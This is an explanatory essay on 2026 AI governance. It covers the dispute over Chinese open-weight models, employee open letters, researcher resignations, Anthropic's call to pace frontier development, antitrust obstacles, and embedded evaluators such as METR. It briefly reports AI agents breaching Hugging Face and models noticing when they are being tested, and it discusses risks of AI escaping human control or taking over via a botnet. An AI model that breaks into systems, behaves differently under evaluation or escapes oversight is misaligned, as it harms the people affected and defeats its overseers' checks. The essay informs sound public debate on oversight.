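On 4 August, the White House told leading American companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to testing under its new voluntary framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. A voluntary framework could not have compelled Moonshot to take part, but officials could have downloaded its models and tested them. Neither side had asked for the exemption. It was a setback for Amodei, and the letter's signers had praised rigorous evaluation. It also gives American developers that accept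 testing a reason to worry that their Chinese competitors will release models sooner.

The administration also put off its tougher measures. By mid-October it had not placed any Chinese open-weight developer on its trade blacklist over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November it was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes as a way to discourage that use without new restrictions. The New York Times attributed the original retreat to the industry's outcry. But President Trump was also due to meet China's leader, Xi Jinping, in September, so the letter may have mattered less than this account suggests.

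### Whether business models explain the positions

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public, so free competitors to their closed models threatened them at a bad time. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

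Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in keeping open models available. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic want to rely less on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia may need the users of open models as customers. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that it would welcome "price pressure". Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. Mistral's business depends on companies being free to adapt its models.

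Commercial interest explains the positions of researchers and nonprofits less well. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on technology, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). Researchers also have an interest in open models, but it is not commercial, and much of the public shares it.

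OpenAI's decision to sign the letter is harder to explain. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. One OpenAI executive had spoken of a "dystopian hellscape" dominated by Chinese open-source technology, according to Semafor's *US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI* (2026). The New York Times later reported that OpenAI was privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models despite having signed. OpenAI said publicly that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" but a reason for a national framework.

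These positions can be reconciled if OpenAI supports open models in general but wants action against companies that copy closed ones, a view compatible with the letter. OpenAI may also have feared that officials who could ban a Chinese model would soon decide which American models to allow, as Forlini suggests. But if the reports of private lobbying are right, someone who knew only that OpenAI had signed the letter would have expected it to oppose restrictions it was requesting. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing what it asked officials to do.

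A closed-model developer can also profit from openness. Willison (2026) reproduces a 2022 email from Sam Altman to OpenAI's board, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Commercial interest could thus have led OpenAI to support or oppose open models, so it doesn't reliably predict what such a company will do.

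Anthropic fits the prediction only in part. Amodei rejected a ban on cheap Chinese models even though it would have helped Anthropic's sales. But chip controls would hold back the same competitors, and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's products, so rejecting the ban was not much of a sacrifice. Anthropic's support for testing is better evidence of sincerity, because the tests would apply to its own models too. Earlier that summer it had endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that both companies lobbied for federal reviews to cover Meta and SpaceX as well. A developer that expects the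 government to review its own models has a competitive reason to want its rivals reviewed, but a fair rule would cover them anyway.

Meta had changed its position more than once. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). By the time Meta signed the letter a year later, its newest models were closed. Fast Company Middle East cited Zuckerberg's support for open weights as an example of how easy advocacy can be, and described Meta as unlikely to open its Muse Spark models soon.

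Less than two weeks later, on 10 August, Meta said it was releasing the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and would release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Zuckerberg told Axios that centralised control of AI worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI or Anthropic. But Meta cannot take back weights once it has published them, so the release is much better evidence of its intentions than its signature was.

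## Employees of rival companies ask for a way to slow down

Some Meta employees did not share Zuckerberg's view of the risks. On 28 July, Zuckerberg complained that rival developers' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The same day, Meta's chief AI scientist and 61 colleagues appeared among the 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter by employees of AI companies.

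The letter's only request is that the US government back international work on technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. The signers saw a real risk that this would speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They added that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

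| | Signers at launch | Share of staff that evening | Senior signers | Company endorsed the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Jared Kaplan, chief science officer | Yes |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Yes |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; Anca Dragan, head of AI safety and alignment | No |
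| Meta | 62 | – | Shengjia Zhao, chief AI scientist; Dawn Song, vice-president for AI research | No |

The percentages come from a rough calculation based on LinkedIn headcounts, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Google's is probably too high, because it compares signers from all of Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Mistral had one signer, who was anonymous.

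Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter. It had 1,293 signers by 30 July, including Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. Willison counted 1,324 on 2 August.

At launch, 267 signers withheld their names, so readers had to trust the organisers to check that these people worked where they claimed. One signer who appears under a pseudonym, an OpenAI researcher known online as Roon, said the organisers had received Roon's real name but preferred to print the famous one.

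### What the signers disagreed about

Seventy signers left public comments, which show that they agreed on little beyond the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". David Clyde, also of OpenAI, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. But Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Song called pacing a "heavy-handed and potentially extreme measure" that the world might never need. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that a careless attempt could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a sudden reaction to a crisis.

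They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic thought the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments and called for binding regulation now. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI gave "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", opposing regulatory capture and distrusting what any government might do with such powerful technology.

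On China, Michael Thiessen of Google thought Beijing was interested in cooperating on safety and wanted to take up that interest, while Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead. Signers also disagreed on what slowing down meant. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that it meant moving more research to safety, not doing less research.

Only about 6% of the signers commented, so nobody can tell how many held each view.

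### What a narrow text gains and loses

Mowshowitz attributes the large number of signatures to the letter's wording. The letter asks for preparation instead of action, uses the word "pace" instead of "pause", and does not mention extinction. This meant that both people who want a slowdown this year and people who hope one never happens could sign it.

A letter like this helps a coalition. Askell and colleagues argued that cooperation may never start unless rivals know that they share a concern, and Schulman gave almost the same reason for signing. The tools for slowing down would also take time to build, whatever the signers thought about using them. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, said that such letters give officials cover to act on a subject they know they don't understand.

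But the letter drew broad support partly because it was ambiguous. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the race, called the letter progress but said it was "softpedaling". He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while signers meant machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate and thinks it was worth it. CNN wrongly reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI down, which many of them would have refused to do.

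The letter also contained no requests to companies, so they were free to carry on as before. OpenAI had endorsed it, and two of the company's most senior researchers had signed it. On 28 August, exactly a month after the letter appeared, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor the two researchers had broken their word. Rivals could learn from the letter that OpenAI's leaders saw a danger, but little about whether the company would slow down.

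The organisers could have kept the same text and also asked each signer a question, such as whether they would support a slowdown now if every leading company joined. Rivals would have learned more from the totals for each company than from another few hundred names.

### When management approves

The companies' endorsements probably helped the letter in Washington, since any system for pacing AI development would need their cooperation. But they also made the letter weaker evidence of what employees think. The day after it was published, Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

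Some people suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were secretly behind the letter and had used the nonprofits to make it look more spontaneous. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* put the chance of this at about 30%, before discussing Altman's remark. The remark makes some version of the theory more likely, though helping with the wording is much less than running the campaign. The post also noted that Amodei's name was missing at first and suggested that he might have waited to avoid pressuring employees. Anyone at Anthropic who signed after him knew that the chief executive approved.

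To see why approval matters, suppose that half of a company's employees are dissenters, who want it to slow down even at great cost to its business. These numbers are again only illustrative. If managers support a letter, 30% of dissenters sign it and so do 20% of the others, some of them to please their bosses. If managers oppose it, only 15% of dissenters sign, but just 2% of the others do. The chance that a particular signer is a dissenter is then

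0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60 with management's support, and

0.15 / (0.15 + 0.02) ≈ 0.88 without it.

The letter that managers oppose gets about a third as many signatures, but each is much stronger evidence of dissent. By this reasoning, a signature from an employee of Meta, whose chief executive was publicly attacking such warnings, is better evidence of dissent than one from an employee of Anthropic. Even at Meta, though, the chief scientist's name gave junior staff some protection.

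### The Pentagon letter

Five months earlier, employees had put pressure on their own managers by signing a letter. The US Department of War wanted AI suppliers to permit "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department was negotiating with Google and OpenAI for the terms Anthropic had rejected.

In late February, employees of those two companies published *We Will Not Be Divided*, which urged their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same two uses. The signers accused the government of playing the companies off against each other, which they said "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Their reasoning is that of a stag hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it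 expects the other to, but here it applies to a customer's demands rather than a race.

The organisers said they had verified the signatures and had no ties to any AI company. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that when the letter had just over 450 signers, almost 400 came from Google and only about half gave their names. More than three-quarters of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* at launch gave their names. The difference suggests that people thought the Pentagon letter was riskier to sign, though they may have feared the government as much as their employers.

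The letter did not produce a joint refusal. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same red lines as Anthropic. But hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI made its own deal, seemingly on the terms Anthropic had rejected (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign companies. By then the letter had nearly 900 signers.

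OpenAI told NPR (2026) that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. If the contract rules out both, OpenAI kept its promise to its staff and gave the military a supplier that sets limits. But some analysts found wide loopholes in the language. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned, saying these lines "deserved more deliberation than they got".

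Google's employees also failed, even though some were very senior. More than 30 people from Google and OpenAI, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic's lawsuit against the government in a court brief. In April, over 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse classified work entirely, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. Google then signed a deal that reportedly had even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's.

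Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had drafted 25 pages of alternative terms, left in June. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner points out that Dean and Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner thinks people who make such a pledge should explain how their conduct fits it, say they no longer hold it, or quit. If they stay and say nothing, rivals and governments learn to discount their next promise.

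Hassabis has said that he wanted a seat at the table to help decide safety questions. Turner concedes that his presence may have prevented something worse, though outsiders can't know whether it did. Dean has since left Google, according to the discussion under Turner's post *Why I left Google DeepMind*, but his reasons are unclear.

Employees have successfully pressured an AI developer before. In 2018, thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work, so the protest probably had little effect on what the military got.

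### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He said many at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the danger but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because nobody else would be as careful.

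Reports differ on the date of the announcement and on Coxon's job. Nolan dates the announcement to Monday, but PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) give Tuesday, 8 September. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Anthropic researcher resigns over fears that AI could slip beyond human control* describes Coxon as in charge of training the company's models, while SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) calls him a member of the pretraining team. The second description is almost certainly right, because Nicholas Joseph wrote in a July comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he led pretraining at Anthropic.

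Mrinank Sharma's departure from Anthropic in February was a separate case. NDTV overstated Sharma's role in its headline, *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'*. Sharma led the safeguards research team, not all of the company's safety work.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would have to cut corners later if the race went on. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called him a whistleblower, though he did not accuse the company of hiding anything.

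Two colleagues who stayed at Anthropic backed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within a decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) aligned with human intentions. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees worried more.

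### Insiders as witnesses

Employees are most useful as witnesses to what they have seen. Coxon said that models noticing when they are being tested was "just a daily fact", and that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. Outsiders can hardly check the second claim, but it fits what Marks wrote. It also fits an anonymous comment on the July letter, in which an Anthropic employee said that people inside the companies were debating whether AI would escape human control in two years or four. These witnesses are not fully independent, since they work together and discuss the same fears.

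Their forecasts deserve less special weight. In a 2022 survey cited by Nolan, the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked about humanity losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate is not much higher, so it does not seem to depend on secret information. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about these risks.

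Sceptics reply that warnings of doom advertise how powerful a product is, and that employees with shares profit if investors are impressed. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon, however, left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so forfeited them. He kept his shares in OpenAI, but a slowdown would probably reduce their value, and he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic. The sacrifice shows that he believed what he said, though he could still be wrong about the future.

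Hubinger and Marks gave up less, and people who think their own work might help to kill everyone have to explain why they still do it. They could answer that safety researchers do more good inside a leading company than outside it. Turner's experience at Google is a reason to ask what those researchers have changed, but Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons suggests that safety staff there have changed some things.

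It also counts in Anthropic's favour that two team leaders felt able to say this under their own names. The Hill reported on a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. If contracts keep employees quiet, their silence is not evidence that a company is safe. A coalition could require its members to release staff from these agreements on safety matters, and a company with nothing to hide would lose very little by doing so.

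### "We will pause if everyone else does"

Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, responded to the July letter by saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." Astral Codex Ten argues against this, estimating that removing any one company would slow AI progress by less than 10%, even if rivals somehow got none of its researchers or computing power. More likely, the researchers would take jobs elsewhere and cloud providers would find other customers, so the leading project might even speed up. The most careful developer would lose its influence over policy, and others would learn from its collapse never to listen to safety advocates.

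The 10% is a guess, and every developer can use the argument to excuse itself. The argument is also about stopping for good. A company that finds a serious fault in its own model can withstand a pause of a few weeks, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face breach, and its staff and customers did not desert it.

Campaigners seeking a longer pause, led by Michael Trazzi, marched on the headquarters of major AI companies to demand that each chief executive formally say they would pause if everyone else did. According to Astral Codex Ten, chief executives had often said something similar informally without following it up. The blog recommends that companies make the statement even at some financial cost, such as the risk of an antitrust lawsuit.

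A strategic company could make this promise too, expecting never to have to pause because its rivals would never agree. The promise is still worth asking for, because if every leading company made it publicly, none could keep saying the others would refuse, and they would have to argue about how to verify a pause instead. A chief executive's refusal would also be informative, since the promise requires nothing unless the rivals stop.

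If "everyone" includes every Chinese developer, the promise may never take effect. According to the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, Coxon was hopeful about agreements among American developers, which he thought the Hugging Face breach had made more feasible, but much less hopeful about preventing a global race. A promise conditional on four or five named American companies would therefore be a harder test of sincerity than one conditional on the whole world.

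A way to slow down also needs a trigger. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated Pausing* that a developer pause certain work whenever its model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be notified and would pause too. Companies could accept this scheme even if they disagreed about whether AI in general is moving too fast, as the July signers plainly did.

On 3 September, five state legislators, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, called on all frontier developers to negotiate a pacing framework immediately and let third parties verify it, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes et al., 2026). The employees had asked the government to build the tools, but the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, so they wanted the companies to start without waiting for a law. They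 said that an agreement among companies would not replace one.

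## The September 2026 call by company heads to slow AI

On 12 September, nine days after the legislators' statement, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). The employees' letter that Amodei signed in July had asked only for the means to slow down. Leaders of several rival companies soon backed the essay, while critics who agreed on little else said that Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace.

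### Two reasons and three steps

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and the employees' letter had already warned about it. The second was the breach at Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei thought a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could have caused a catastrophe. In six to twelve months, such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

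Outsiders can judge the second reason fairly well, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both described the breach in public. Most of the evidence for the first is inside the companies. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a survey that METR thought revealed little about the level of risk, and it overlooked the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially, which Amodei was warning about by September.

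When campaigners first proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense because researchers could not have used the extra time well. The models were too weak to act by themselves or seriously deceive anyone, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways worth studying, and Amodei believes an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would continue training models but take long enough over each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

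| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with lasting, employee-like access check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and assess training as well as finished models | Each company |
| Coordination among democracies | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Companies together, with government support |
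| Global coordination | Agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | Governments |

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting outsiders monitor it regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of other frontier developers. It did not promise to slow down alone, which is consistent with the policy it rewrote in February.

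Bores and colleagues had asked for more. They wanted the companies to negotiate a pacing framework and keep working together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Embedded evaluators could do the checking that such a framework needs, but the shared limits are part of Amodei's second step, which no company can take alone.

### What the other leaders endorsed

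Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the call, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. Altman also said OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few entities control oversight.

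Agreeing with the essay did not commit any of them to a limit or a date. A purely self-interested company head would mostly have acted the same way, which is a reason to give these statements less weight. A company that is behind gains if the front-runner slows down, and any company can praise restraint without giving anything up. Altman's offer would count for more, but only once OpenAI lets evaluators in, because they might then find something embarrassing.

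Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, opposed a slowdown. He said a company that is not confident in a product's safety should not release it. That is the normal rule in most industries, and it puts the responsibility on the people who know the product best. Opposing a slowdown would also serve Nvidia's interests as a seller of AI chips. Whatever his motive, a company can follow Huang's rule and still have a serious accident during testing, since one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased.

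### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". A pacing agreement looks a lot like a cartel. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and courts usually treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal without considering whether it had benefits. If three developers agreed to release no stronger model before March, their customers would have to wait for a better product, and the companies would feel less pressure to cut prices. Customers who proved they had lost money could claim three times their losses.

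Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had stopped its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

The legal risk depends on what the companies do together. A developer that lets evaluators in or delays its own model has made no agreement. Rivals may generally lobby jointly for a law that would slow them all. If they develop common safety tests, a court will usually weigh the benefits against any harm to competition, and it is more likely to approve if each company decides for itself what to do with the results. An agreement to limit how fast models improve is much closer to a cartel.

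Altman thinks the companies can start without an antitrust exemption. He is probably right about evaluators and common tests, but agreeing on a shared ceiling without one looks risky, and a statement by five state legislators would not protect the companies from a federal lawsuit. Congress could remove the problem by setting the limit itself or by exempting a carefully defined agreement.

A self-interested leader can also use antitrust law as an excuse to praise coordination without taking part in it. A company that sincerely sees the law as the obstacle can describe its proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue. If several developers published such requests, rivals and legislators would learn what each was prepared to accept.

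### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. Some facts support the accusation. Anthropic was the leading developer, it asked governments to make its rivals adopt a practice it was adopting anyway, and the evaluator that Amodei named as an example has close ties to Anthropic's staff. Amodei's argument about timing also suits Anthropic, because it implies that slowing down was pointless when OpenAI led and became worthwhile once Anthropic led.

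Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, makes a similar charge but wants more government intervention. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that they remain open to revision if they get in the company's way. The rewritten pause commitment is good evidence for the second claim.

A self-interested company head would also have asked for rules that the company already met, so that part of the essay is weak evidence of Amodei's motives. The request for a limit on self-improving AI is harder to explain by self-interest. If AI systems do speed up the development of their successors, the company with the best models would gain the most from having no limit. But a company head who expected rivals to catch up soon might want a limit that kept the company ahead. Whether the proposal is evidence for or against self-interest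 therefore depends on how long Anthropic expected its lead to last, which outsiders don't know.

Karpf also objects to an industry designing its own oversight, even though Karpf believes that Amodei means what the essay says. This objection concerns legitimacy, since sincerity does not give an executive the right to decide how the industry is overseen. Karpf would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

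Karpf exaggerates in saying that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei asks governments to make evaluators compulsory, and the industry-wide limits in the second step of his essay would need government support. Until a law exists, though, Anthropic chooses who inspects it and on what terms, so Karpf's description fits the present arrangement quite well.

### The share offering and the new models

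Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when the essay appeared, and reportedly planned to tell investors that it saw more than $30 trillion in potential revenue. Karpf concludes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

Frightening claims about a product can impress investors, but a promise to develop it more slowly usually does not. Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to disclose dangers, since investors can sue over concealed risks. A self-interested leader might have written much of the essay for that reason, though probably not the call to slow down. Postponing the offering would have been a sacrifice, leaving Anthropic with less money while its rivals kept raising more, and it would not have slowed anyone else. A sincere leader could therefore also have gone ahead with the offering.

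Anthropic did not stop launching models either. A week after the essay, it said it would keep training and releasing frontier models while it worked with evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. On 22 September, METR published a summary of the tests it had run on Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. Continuing to launch models does not contradict the essay, which explicitly allows training to continue. But a purely self-interested leader would also have released the model, as would a sincere one who thought it useless to slow down alone. Anthropic could distinguish itself from a self-interested leader by announcing in advance how long it will hold its next model for outside evaluation, and then waiting that long even if a rival releases something better.

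### How evaluators make a promise checkable

Suppose a company promises not to let a new model work on its successor until certain safety tests are complete. Customers and rivals cannot see whether the company keeps this promise, because the work and the tests happen internally. An evaluator embedded in the company could, if the terms of the arrangement allowed it.

The evaluator first needs access to the records that would show a breach. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working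 on the same risks.

The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that designs could leak because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Architecture would not matter much for checking the promise in the example, but it could for other promises, since a new design might make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. METR has long regarded readable reasoning as important for safety.

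Documents alone may not be enough. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow interviews with their staff without a manager listening. It also wanted companies to permit prompt publication and be open about the limits on an evaluator's access.

Evaluators' right to publish matters as much as their access. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would gain 3 units by secretly breaking a promise and lose 10 if the breach became public. If outsiders have a 20% chance of finding out, the expected loss is only 2, so a self-interested company breaks the promise. Evaluators who notice 80% of breaches and report 90% of those raise the chance of exposure to 72% and the expected loss to 7.2. But if they report only 25% of the breaches they notice, because they fear losing their access, the chance of exposure falls back to 20% and the company again gains by breaking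 the promise.

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic gave up that control in METR's case, at least on paper, though a self-interested leader would have insisted on it. The company cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly that a redaction was unjustified without revealing what it covered.

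Other evaluators have weaker rights than METR, which is on the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is creating. Evaluators on the middle level get more information than those on the lowest and can publish without Anthropic's approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest level and needs approval to publish. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights after its current review, but until then outsiders can infer very little from SecureBio's silence on a subject.

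Publication still does not punish anyone by itself, but in California it could lead to a penalty under SB 53. A published finding by someone who had seen the internal records would give the attorney general much better evidence than the Midas Project had against OpenAI.

### Whether METR is independent

Sacks and others doubt METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The most widely read version of this charge was a post by the Substack author Kevin Bass, which drew nearly five million views, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Bass claimed that METR ultimately relies on Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, through the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify the claim.

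METR says on its website that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning that companies let it run their models without charge. The funders it names include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. It does not name Coefficient Giving, but its list ends with "many others".

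SE Gyges (2026) points out some indirect links in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. Coefficient Giving, under an earlier name, funded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. METR's recent funding also included $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. SE Gyges suspects everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits this is impossible to prove. METR's *Updates* put its new commitments at about $71 million in the six months to August, so the RAND money would be about a seventh of that if it belongs to the same period. Moskovitz says a foundation holds all the Anthropic shares, and the head of Coefficient Giving denies that they went there.

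Anthropic does not fund METR in cash, and nobody has shown that METR depends on money from Anthropic shares. Anthropic could withdraw the free tokens it gives METR, but METR gets free tokens from several companies and could buy some itself.

The personal ties are a more serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy, used to run Coefficient Giving and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR could meet much of this objection by having an outside firm check each member of the embedded team for conflicts of interest. It already keeps the team's work secret from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic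 on other projects.

METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its social ties are. It publicly rejected the argument in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic later gave it more access. A leader who wanted a compliant inspector would probably have chosen another organization. However, METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the need for good relations with companies influenced its work. It let participating companies drop out silently, disputed redactions only when it had fairly strong grounds, and sometimes refrained from making an unflattering claim. Readers therefore have more reason to trust the criticisms METR publishes than to assume that it found no problems where it published none.

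METR is also small. SE Gyges puts its staff at about 35, and its website lists 25 people as technical staff. Placing six evaluators at each of five frontier developers would take 30 people. Karpf adds that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the company employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. METR's recent funding should help it pay more than Karpf assumed, but it cannot match what the richest companies offer. A ban on joining a company for a year or two after inspecting it would reduce the temptation to please a future employer.

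### Accenture's paid contract

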